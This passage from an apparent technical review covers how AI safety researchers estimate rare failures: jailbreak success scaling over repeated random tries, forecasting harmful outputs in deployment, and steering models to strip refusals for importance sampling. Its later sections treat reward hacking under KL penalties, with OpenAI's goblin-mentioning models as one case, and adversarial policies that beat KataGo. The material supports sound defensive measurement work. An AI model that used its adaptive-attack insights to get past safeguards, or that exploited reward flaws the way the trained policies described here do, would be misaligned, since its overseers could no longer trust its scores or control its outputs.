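In a stricter test of the mechanism, Biroli fitted the smaller model at T = 1 and predicted its success rates at four other temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. Leaving α undivided by T gave errors 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than dividing both barriers by T.

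Biroli also looked for the barriers inside the network, using a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. The probe was applied at the last token of each altered request, before the model began its answer. On requests not used to train it, the probe predicted how far each variation's log success rate lay above or below the request's average, with an R² of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect. Much of a variation's chance of success is therefore fixed before the answer starts. This is expected under any account in which the wording matters, so the result supports the idea of a variation-specific barrier more than the picture of valleys and saddles. The R² was similar on Llama (0.76) but much lower on Gemma (0.19), where the variations differed less from one another.

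All five models in the study have between three and nine billion parameters, and the main results come from one set of requests. Biroli also tested one model on a second set, where the barrier model's error was 0.11 and the Beta law's was 0.19.

The automatic judge behind the main results is a bigger problem. It flagged 4.4 percent of the smaller Qwen model's answers as harmful, but when Biroli checked a sample of 500 answers by hand, only 14 percent of its flags held up. A stricter judge flagged 0.3 percent, and 79 percent of its flags held up. Under the stricter judge, the barrier model still had smaller errors than the Beta law (0.02 and 0.03, against 0.19 and 0.24). The barrier model's form therefore holds under both judges, but the barrier heights depend on the judge, and the main figures are not rates of real harm.

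A judge's mistakes add up over repeated tries. On the 20 hardest requests, the main judge wrongly flagged about 1.4 percent of answers as harmful. At that rate, 100 tries would produce at least one false "jailbreak" 76 percent of the time, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by reading every answer their judge flagged.

### Does the power law give way to an exponential?

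Under Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution, some requests have success probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, so the power law continues forever. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, find that it can end. They attached adversarial text, some of it produced by GCG, to each request and then sampled many answers. Without the added text, survival followed a power law. With it, survival on weaker models fell as

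N^(−ν) × exp(−μN)

According to their theorem, the exponential depends on how safe the safest requests are. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request produces a harmful answer 1 percent of the time, μ is about 0.01, and the exponential dominates after a few hundred tries. They illustrate the change with a spin glass, a physics model of a disordered magnet, in which possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe. Weak adversarial text shifts a little probability towards the unsafe clusters but leaves some requests nearly safe, while strong text leaves no requests nearly safe. A stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, followed a power law even under attack.

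Biroli disagrees with both accounts. In the barrier model, p is approximately log-normal across requests, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Very hard requests are then rarer than under any power law, and the exponent b keeps rising with N. For the larger Qwen model, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000, so the share of surviving requests removed by doubling the number of tries rose from about 20 percent to about 46 percent. A rising exponent would also explain why Hughes and colleagues' straight-line forecasts were too low for the models with the highest success rates.

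Biroli attributes the exponential to the finite size of the test set. Any finite set contains a hardest request. Once the others have been jailbroken, the average depends only on that request, whose chance of surviving repeated attempts falls exponentially, regardless of the pattern across the rest. This explanation predicts that the switch to an exponential comes later in larger sets, as it did in random subsets of the 400 requests.

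This shows that a small test set can produce an exponential, but not that one produced Halder and colleagues' result, since Biroli didn't repeat their attack. Running that attack on larger and larger sets of requests would help settle this. If the adversarial text really leaves no request nearly safe, the switch should eventually stop moving as the sets grow. The judge would need checking too, because a constant false-alarm rate gives even a perfectly safe request a minimum "success" rate, which produces a genuine exponential in the data.

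### When tries are not independent

All of these formulas multiply the chances of failure together, which is valid only if the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a figure for N tries means little unless the tries differ, which requires randomness in the prompt, the model or its defences. An attacker who repeatedly sends the same text to a chatbot at temperature zero effectively makes one try.

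Partial dependence between attempts also matters. Suppose one variation in ten has a 20 percent chance of success and the others have none, so the average is 2 percent. An attacker who tries a hundred fresh variations once each has an 87 percent chance of at least one success. Sampling a hundred answers to a single variation gives only about a 10 percent chance, because nine times out of ten the attacker has picked a variation that never works.

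An attacker who learns from each try can succeed far more often than the formula predicts. If p is one in a million, 1,000 independent tries have about a 0.1 percent chance of at least one success. If the attacker instead learns enough from each try to raise p by 1 percent of its current value, that chance is about 88 percent. Biroli therefore states that the barrier model doesn't describe iterative attacks such as GCG, and Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive jailbreaks from their forecasts for the same reason.

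One of Biroli's experiments directly compared random noise with deliberately chosen noise. Biroli moved random noise four standard deviations in the direction that the probe associated with a lower barrier, then rescaled it to its original length. Gaussian noise of the same length has the same probability density, so the chosen noise was as likely as the original draw by that measure. The chosen noise raised the success rate from 5.6 to 38 percent, while moving the noise equally far in a random direction gave a rate of 5.8 percent. With the stricter judge, the chosen noise raised the rate from 0.7 to 1.8 percent.

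Random noise reaches four standard deviations along any given direction only about once in 30,000 draws. As with the image classifiers, an attacker who chooses the noise can therefore gain a great deal without making it larger or individually less likely than a typical random draw.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran compare four kinds of adaptive attack by computing effort instead of number of tries, and fit a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tests more than 500 pairings of an attacking language model with a target, and finds that success depends on the attacker's capability relative to the target's, a difference that random misspellings don't measure.

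### What random tries can tell a defender

A defender can use a modest number of random tries to forecast how many requests in a particular set will succeed after many more tries of the same kind. The evidence is strongest for forecasts of about ten times as many tries. The same method can estimate how many tries an attacker needs. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and colleagues predicted that getting 95 percent of requests to succeed would take 466 tries, and it took 484.

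Forecasts for individual requests are much weaker. If n tries at a request all fail, its success probability p could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Showing directly that p is below one in a million would take about three million tries without a success. A fitted law can give estimates below this limit only by assuming that the hardest requests follow the same pattern as the others, and the Beta and log-normal laws differ most on those requests.

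A forecast also applies only to the kind of variation that the defender tested. When Biroli doubled the strength of the noise on the smaller Qwen model, the average barrier fell from 6.8 to 3.0 nats, which made a typical try about 40 times as likely to succeed. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, combining random variation with another known jailbreak cut the number of tries needed to succeed on 74 percent of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet from about 6,000 to 274. These tests also don't predict how often ordinary users will receive a harmful answer, since that depends on what those users ask.

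Forecasts based on random tries can make a defence look stronger than it is. If a developer makes every p a hundred times smaller, an attacker who relies on chance needs a hundred times as many tries. An attacker who raises p by 1 percent with each try needs only about 460 extra tries.

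## Rare harmful outputs in ordinary use of chatbots

Most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to make it misbehave, but they send so many messages that even very unlikely failures happen. Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If one message in a million led to a harmful answer, ChatGPT would give about 2,500 harmful answers a day. A tester who sent 10,000 typical messages would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing one.

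Chance enters in two places. Users happen to send certain prompts, and the model then picks the words of its answer partly at random. If P(x) is the share of messages that consist of prompt x, and p(x) is the probability that the model answers x harmfully, the expected number of harmful answers to n messages is

n × Σ P(x) p(x)

The same number of harmful answers can come from many prompts that rarely cause them or from one rare prompt that always does. Suppose that one message in 10,000 touches on a sensitive subject, and that the model answers such messages harmfully one time in 10,000. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that makes 250,000 sensitive messages and 25 harmful answers. The daily total is also 25 if the model always answers one peculiar prompt harmfully and one message in 100 million contains it. A tester can find the first problem by sampling many answers to a few sensitive prompts,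 but can find the second only by trying the right prompt.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and sees no failure still learns something useful, because some of those prompts came closer to causing a failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast failures across many more prompts. It gives each prompt x an elicitation probability, p(x), which is the chance that the model fails when given that prompt. If the failure is one specific harmful sentence, the developer can calculate p(x) directly from the model's word probabilities, even when it is far too small to measure by sampling.

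They first convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The inner part, −log p, is the surprisal of a harmful answer in nats, so a higher score means a likelier failure. They then take the ten highest scores from the test and fit a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and a is negative. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which deals with the largest of many random draws. For a broad class of distributions, the share of draws above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises. Extending the line to S = 1/n gives the score that about one prompt in n exceeds. Converted back, the result is a power law for the surprisal at that level:

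−log pₙ = C n^(−k), with k = −1/a

Suppose the line puts the one-in-100 prompt at 20 nats and the one-in-1,000 prompt at 10. Each further factor of ten in rarity then halves the surprisal. The last column of the table is the frequency of the prompt times the chance of a harmful answer, which shows roughly how much prompts at each level of rarity add to the failure rate.

| Rarity of the prompt | Surprisal of a harmful answer | Chance of a harmful answer | Rarity × chance |
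|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 nats | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 nats | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 nats | 0.7% | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 nats | 8% | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.25 nats | 29% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

Most failures in this example come from prompts that are neither very common nor the most dangerous. A failure on a one-in-n prompt has a negative log-probability of log n for the prompt plus −log pₙ for the answer. This total is lowest, at 14.0 nats, for the one-in-100,000 prompt. A failure on that prompt is the closest thing here to an instanton, but failures on slightly more common or slightly rarer prompts are nearly as likely. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably include none this dangerous.

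Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model without safety training wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

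They also forecast how often a request would make a harmful keyword likely when the test had contained no such request. Their typical error was a factor of six or seven, while the bell-curve forecast was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. Their forecasts of the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment would be harmful were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude. This chance could be high even when no single request was likely to fail, because small probabilities add up over many requests.

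One experiment by Jones and colleagues is closer to ordinary use. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to set up a chatbot as, say, a sales or medical assistant. With these prompts, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer was power-seeking or resisted shutdown. When no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, while the bell curve's forecast was off by 0.18. The advantage is small, and a choice between two written options may not predict what a model does when it acts freely.

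These forecasts all assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. In the experiments this was true because one model wrote both sets from the same instructions. Pernice and Aranguri point out that the power law may therefore describe how prompts vary within a dataset more than how the model's answers vary. The forecasts also assume that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the curve. If one prompt in a million is dangerous for an unrelated reason, the ten highest scores from a test of 1,000 prompts contain no sign of it.

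### Regrowing a story from a random point

Dorman and colleagues, a group of physicists, keep the prompt fixed and study only the randomness of the answer. They give each text x a score φ(x) and tilt the model's distribution by exp(−λφ(x)), so a negative λ makes high-scoring texts common and a positive λ makes low-scoring ones common. To sample from the tilted distribution, they use a method that chemists developed for rare changes in molecules. The sampler cuts the current text at a random point, keeps everything before the cut and lets the model write a new ending. For texts of equal length, it accepts the new version with probability

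min(1, exp(−λ[φ(new) − φ(old)]))

The model's probabilities cancel out of this rule because the model wrote the new ending, so the method needs only the texts, not the model's weights. An earlier cut replaces more of the text, from a few words for a cut near the end to almost all of it for a cut near the beginning.

A run at one value of λ covers only part of the range of scores, so Dorman and colleagues combine runs at ten strengths in each direction with some ordinary samples. If run j used tilt λⱼ and contributed Nⱼ texts, each text in the combined pool gets the weight

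w(x) = 1 / Σⱼ [Nⱼ exp(−λⱼφ(x)) / Zⱼ]

where Zⱼ is the constant that makes the tilted probabilities add up to one. Nobody knows these constants in advance. But neighbouring runs overlap, and they have to agree on how common the shared scores are, which is enough to solve for all the constants together. The weights of the failing texts then add up to the estimated probability of failure.

The test model, TinyStories-8M, has eight million parameters and writes children's stories. Each story began with the same few words about a rhinoceros and continued for 100 tokens. The main score was a readability index that estimates a reader's age from the lengths of words and sentences. Because the model writes for children, text that only a university student could follow is a failure, but it is harmless to study.

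Each method generated about 400 million tokens. Ordinary sampling produced few or no texts in the tails, while the tilted runs covered the whole range and estimated densities orders of magnitude lower. Doubling the run length changed some far-tail estimates by nearly their full value, so the estimates there are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

The hardest texts to read scored high on the readability index without being sophisticated prose. One had a character called "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" dozens of times. The index rises with average word length, so one very long word can raise it a lot. No human would write such a text, but the model gave it a high probability compared with other hard-to-read texts. The model is unlikely to start the repetition, but once it has, each further "ru" lowers the text's probability very little.

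The sampler has trouble when no nearby outputs resemble the failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026) tested it on a simpler event, the appearance of a chosen word. The sampler estimated fairly common events accurately but never produced the word when its probability was below about 10⁻⁵. Its computing budget in this test was small, slightly more than the paper's own method used for an estimate from 128 samples. Even so, the sampler has little to guide it when the score barely changes until the failure happens.

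### Sampling from a model made unsafe on purpose

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 of its answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent. Some of this increase may come from mistakes by the automatic judge, which add up over repeated samples as they do over repeated jailbreak attempts.

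Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling from an unsafe variant of the same model, which often gives harmful answers. To create this variant, they "steer" the model by averaging its internal activations on harmful examples, subtracting the average on harmless ones, and adding the difference to its activations while it writes.

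The importance weight of an answer is a product over all its words, so small differences multiply. If the variant makes each of 200 words 5 percent more likely than the original does, the weight is about 1 in 17,000. Angell and colleagues limit this effect by blending the variant's word probabilities with the original's, and by switching back to the original model after a certain number of words. They use a small share of the requests to choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point, aiming to bring the variant as close as possible in KL divergence to the original model's own harmful answers.

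This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, where plain sampling would have a 5 percent chance of producing even one harmful answer. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in reply to innocent but leading questions, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

The lowest estimates are much harder to trust. For one request to Phi-4, the method gave a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², but the 10,000 plain reference samples can't measure probabilities below 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the reference samples contained no harmful answers. A steered model may also misbehave differently from the original. If it rarely produces the original's typical harmful answers, most estimates will be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high.

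Pernice and Aranguri blend the scores that Qwen 3 4B and an unsafe variant without its refusal mechanism give to each possible next word, and measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request. As the blend moves towards the original model, the logarithm of this rate falls in roughly a straight line, which they extend to estimate the original model's rate. Among requests that the original model refused 100 times out of 100, the method identified the ones the model would eventually answer as accurately as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many answers. This tested only how well the method ranks requests, so its estimated probabilities may be less accurate. A straight line could also miss a second kind of failure that becomes the main one only close to the original model, as the disc did when the noise fell in the half-plane example.

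### Training a sampler, or splitting promising answers

*Iterative Unalignment* trains the unsafe variant instead of steering it, and doesn't need examples of the failure to begin. Training rewards a signal related to the failure, such as the probability of a chosen word at each step, and penalizes KL divergence from the original model. The paper's formula for the relative variance of an estimate from N samples shows why both parts matter:

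(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is how often the variant fails, and χ² measures how unevenly it covers the original model's failures. If the variant fails half the time and covers those failures perfectly, 128 samples give an error of about 9 percent. The training procedure strengthens the penalty when the importance weights become too uneven.

The weights can reveal only failures that the variant produces. Suppose 90 percent of a model's failures are of one kind and 10 percent are of another, and training makes only the second kind common in the variant. A few hundred samples might then contain no failures of the first kind. The samples' weights would look even, but the estimate would be a tenth of the true rate. The paper warns that its measure of evenness can't rule this out.

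The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For most events, they used the appearance of a chosen word in a short text, because they could calculate its probability accurately down to 10⁻⁹. For GPT-2 events between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 95 percent of estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 15 of the calculated probability. Even including training, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the events below 10⁻⁷. For some events near 10⁻⁴, training took more computation than it saved. None of these events is harmful, and a good training signal for a real harm, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, would be harder to find.

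Liu and colleagues (October 2026) use only the original model, without an unsafe variant. Their "weighted ensemble" method lets the model write many answers in parallel and pauses every few words to sort the unfinished answers into groups. Suppose 100 answers each have a weight of 0.01, and 98 look harmless while two look worrying. The method copies the worrying answers and thins out the harmless ones until each group has 50. The worrying answers still have a total weight of 0.02, now 0.0004 each, and the harmless ones still have a total of 0.98. When the answers are finished, the total weight of the harmful ones is the estimated probability of a harmful answer.

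The estimate is correct on average however the method sorts the answers, but poor sorting makes it very noisy. In one task, a small model had a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ of writing a toxic children's story. Sorting at random gave an estimate of zero in 91 percent of runs. Sorting by a toxicity score alone was also worse than plain sampling, because the first words of a story seldom show whether it will become toxic. The best version, which sorted first by the model's internal activations and later by the score, was about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

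Angell and colleagues' method did worse on this task. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ expected from plain sampling with the same number of samples. Its large advantage in the earlier tests therefore doesn't hold for every model and kind of harm. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted ensemble came closer to the reference in the three categories in Liu and colleagues' main results. But in the disinformation category, where 2.6 percent of answers were harmful, plain sampling would have been about as precise.

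### One kind of failure or many

Instanton theory predicts that, when noise is weak, nearly all rare failures happen in the same way. The repeated "ru" is the most instanton-like result here, since it reaches an extreme score with little loss of probability. It is less certain how much of the tail such texts make up. Dorman and colleagues capped the readability score at 15 partly because the sampler rejected nearly every change to a text of this kind once it had found one.

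Harmful answers to different requests seem to share a first step. Angell and colleagues used one steering direction per model for all 313 requests, and it made harmful answers more common across very different subjects, probably because a model has to fail to refuse before it can say anything harmful. This evidence is somewhat circular, because a sampler that suppresses refusals will mostly find failures that begin with a failure to refuse.

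After that step, the failures look diverse. *Iterative Unalignment* measured how often three chosen words appear in a given order and in any order. Across five sets of words, the given order accounted for only 7 to 39 percent of the texts that contained all three. The any-order events were more common, but estimating them usually took more samples because the variant had to cover several ways of producing the words.

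Liu and colleagues also tested estimates for failures that a sampler was not built to find. After sampling, they lowered the toxicity threshold, which made failures about 6.6 times as probable. With the old samples, Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the new probability by 58 percent, while the best weighted ensembles were within about 2 percent of the reference. The unsafe variant had mostly written the most toxic stories and seldom the milder ones that now counted as failures.

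A developer might therefore prevent many failures by strengthening refusals, since many seem to happen after the model fails to refuse. Blocking only the most likely harmful answer would prevent far fewer, because many others are almost as likely.

### When users learn what works

An estimate of how often a fixed prompt produces harmful outputs stays valid until the model changes, but an estimate for a whole service also depends on P(x), the mix of prompts, which users can change even if the model stays the same. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it as they discover what it can do, but their experiments vary only the number of prompts.

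Small changes in the wording of a harmful request can greatly change the chance that a model answers it. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19 percent for the most dangerous rewording.

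Suppose this rewording is the only dangerous one of the 26 versions. A user who picks a version at random and asks once has a 0.7 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, but one who rewords the question after every refusal and tries all 26 has a 19 percent chance. This user doesn't need to know about jailbreaks, since people often rephrase a question when they don't like the answer.

Users also tell each other which wordings get harmful answers. If one message in ten million contains the dangerous wording, a service with 2.5 billion messages a day gets 250 such messages and gives about 48 harmful answers a day. If the wording becomes a hundred times as common, the service gives about 4,800. This hardly changes the overall mix of messages (the KL divergence is only 0.00004 nats per message). A developer who already tracked that wording would notice the rise at once, but one who watched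 only the general mix of subjects probably wouldn't.

A popular product can also cause failures to cluster. If a company happens to choose a system prompt that makes bad answers likely, that prompt applies to all its customers, so their failures occur together. A forecast that treats every prompt as a separate draw would predict failures that are more spread out.

Angell and colleagues tested a forecast of the most dangerous wording by randomly splitting 7,725 reworded requests and using 30 percent to predict the rest. The forecast worked well, but versions of the same request fell on both sides of the split, so the prompts being predicted closely resembled those used to make the forecast. For conversations with several turns, they suggest adding a simulated user who reacts to each answer. The estimate could then include people who rephrase after a refusal, but it would depend on how realistically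 the simulated user behaves.

Jones and colleagues suggest refitting their forecast during deployment as new prompts arrive. Refitting can track gradual changes, but a wording that spreads in a day may cause many failures before the forecast is updated. A developer can prepare for that by calculating how common each of the most dangerous known wordings would have to become to cause a given amount of harm. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a wording that elicits a harmful answer 19 percent of the time would produce 1,000 such answers a day once about one message in 475,000 contained it.

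## Trained policies that steer towards failures

Training can make a failure more common in a model's behaviour by rewarding it whenever it occurs, much as a wording that gets harmful answers can spread because users copy it from one another. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers can seldom measure exactly what they want and so reward a stand-in, such as a user's rating or a passed test. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the stand-in without doing the intended job.

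### How a penalty shapes the exploit

A system in training is known as a policy, because it gives a probability π(x) to every output x it might produce. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe many methods of tuning language models as attempts to maximize

E[r(x)] − β D(π‖π₀)

Here E is the average over the policy's outputs, r(x) is the reward, π₀ is the starting model, D is the KL divergence and β is the price of each nat. To find the best policy, define

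π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r(x) = β log Z + β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)), and putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β D(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. This policy is the starting model exponentially tilted by the reward, with λ = 1/β.

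When two outputs have the same reward, the tilted policy keeps their relative odds from the starting model. If a common trick and a rare one exploit the reward equally well, the policy mostly uses the common one. The penalty therefore favours the least unlikely form of a flaw, much as adaptive stress testing does by adding log-likelihood to its learner's reward.

The preference weakens as β falls. Suppose a starting model nearly always gives an honest answer, which gets a reward of 0. One time in 10,000 it pads the answer with impressive jargon, which gets an inflated reward of 5. One time in a billion it writes a string of symbols, which gets an inflated reward of 6.

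| β | Honest answers | Jargon | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.00004% |
| 0.5 | 31.2% | 68.8% | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | practically none | 82% | 18% |
| 0.05 | practically none | 0.02% | 99.98% |

A strong penalty leads the policy to the flaw a tester would have found first by sampling the starting model. If the penalty is weak, the policy selects failures by score alone, as an attacker would, and a slightly higher reward outweighs odds of 100,000 to 1 against a failure.

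The value of β also determines whether a repair lasts. If the developers correct the reward for jargon, the symbols appear in only 0.016 percent of answers at β = 0.5 but in almost all answers at β = 0.1.

OpenAI found a flaw of the likely kind in its own models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then strengthened the habit by training later models on some of these models' outputs. Such loops matter because, by the formula, k rounds of training at β have the same effect as one round at β/k if each round starts from the previous round's model and uses the same reward. For the model in the table, honest answers would fall from 98.5 percent after one round at β = 1 to 31.2 percent after two and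 0.3 percent after three, even though the penalty is equally strong in every round.

### Choosing the best of n answers

A developer can also leave the model as it is, draw n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. To find how far this moves the output, let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over that density. Since log u averages −1/n, the result is

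log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 3.6 nats for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and earns a reward for 1. Even if the selected answer is certain to be 1, the KL divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when each possible answer is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain a repeat, as with long texts.

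*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the selected answers, at n − 1 − log n. For n = 1,000, this bound is 992 nats. It is so large because the selection almost never returns the mediocre answers that the starting model often gives.

Two policies with the same KL divergence can differ greatly in how often they exploit a rare flaw, and a developer who monitors only the divergence cannot tell them apart. Choosing the best of n samples can make an answer at most n times as likely. If answers that exploit the flaw earn the highest reward and have a total probability of one in a million, the best of 1,000 samples will exploit it about 0.1 percent of the time. A trained policy with the same divergence, 5.9 nats, could exploit it 48 percent of the time if training raised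 the probability of only those answers.

### When a tiny divergence buys an enormous reward

The tilting formula works only if Z is finite, which depends on how often the starting model produces extreme rewards. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the case where Z is infinite. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the real quality of an output and X is the measurement error.

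Suppose first that real quality V and the error X are independent and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Tilting by exp(U/β) raises the average of each by 1/β. At β = 0.2, the measured reward rises by 10, real quality rises by 5, and the divergence is 25 nats. Half of the measured gain is real however far training goes. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, only a tenth of the gain would be real, but quality would still improve as training continued.

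Heavy tails change this. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues plot one example, the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which the chance is about 1.1/x³. A policy could match the starting model except that, with probability 10/t, it produces outputs with an error above some threshold t.

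| Threshold t | Starting model's chance of exceeding t | New policy's chance | Gain in average measured reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10% | 15 | 1.05 nats |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 nats |
| 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats |

The gain stays at 15 while the KL divergence needed to achieve it falls towards zero. Real quality doesn't improve, because the policy selects outputs for their error. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, raising their average by 15 would require a KL divergence of 37.5 nats.

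The difference comes from the divergence needed to make a rare event certain, which is −log p for an event of probability p. A policy that produces the event only a small fraction a of the time has a divergence of roughly a × log(a/p). In a heavy tail, the reward t grows faster than log(1/p), so rarer and more extreme outputs give more reward per nat of divergence. In a bell curve, log(1/p) grows as the square of t, so more extreme outputs give less reward per nat. Kwa and colleagues prove that any heavy tail allows an arbitrarily large average reward at an arbitrarily small divergence. The proof also applies to language models because each new token simply extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

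Heavy tails also change what a rare event looks like. In the coin example, an improbable number of heads came from a slight bias in every toss, but an improbably large sum of heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from a single extreme value. For the same reason, outputs with very high measured reward are on average no better than ordinary ones if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail.

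Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome if the error depends on quality. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard bell curve, but only mediocre outputs, with a quality between −1 and 1, have any measurement error. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to mediocre outputs. As the required score rises, the average quality of the outputs that meet it approaches 1 (the paper gives 0, but the highest scores go mostly to outputs near the top of the mediocre range). Kwa and colleagues use this kind of dependence to explain earlier experiments in which training against small reward models eventually lowered real quality.

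They don't claim that training must end in the heavy-tailed trap. The low-divergence policies exist, but many others also score highly, and the details of a training run determine which one it reaches. They think the trap is more likely when developers hold the divergence fixed. A policy that already earns a very large reward from occasional hacks can then gain more by giving up quality to make each hack more extreme. Bounding the reward removes this problem but can cause others. For example, a trading program whose reward ignores very large losses has no incentive to avoid them.

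### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's rewards for random tokens looked like a bell curve, and so did Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify.

A search for extreme rewards with a faster version of GCG also found text that was very unlikely under the Llama model, with a log-probability of about −1,340 for the best result. A policy that used this text for 1 percent of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, it could instead always give an answer from the top 1 in 630,000 of the Llama model's own answers, ranked by reward, so a policy trained with a KL penalty would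 have no reason to use the text.

This is fair evidence that these two models don't have tails heavy enough to cause the trap at ordinary divergences. But a sample of 16,000 can't reveal a heavy tail that starts at one in a million, and a gradient search can miss isolated high scores. Both models are also small and old by the standards of 2026. Many rewards for coding and mathematics can't have heavy tails because they are only pass or fail.

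### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

A policy with no likelihood penalty can find failures that ordinary operation would almost never produce. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponents could make only legal moves and were trained only to win. During training they could query KataGo's neural network but had no access to its weights.

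The first opponent was trained with 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead. It claimed one corner and scattered stones through the territory that KataGo seemed to own. KataGo then passed, the opponent passed too, and the game ended. Human players would have treated the scattered stones as lost, but under the computer rules that KataGo used, those stones prevented KataGo from scoring the territory.

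Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a rule against passing too early, and the opponent then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new opponent against the repaired program, using about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The new opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until just before the capture, often until one move before.

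| Positions KataGo examined per move | Early-passing rule | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

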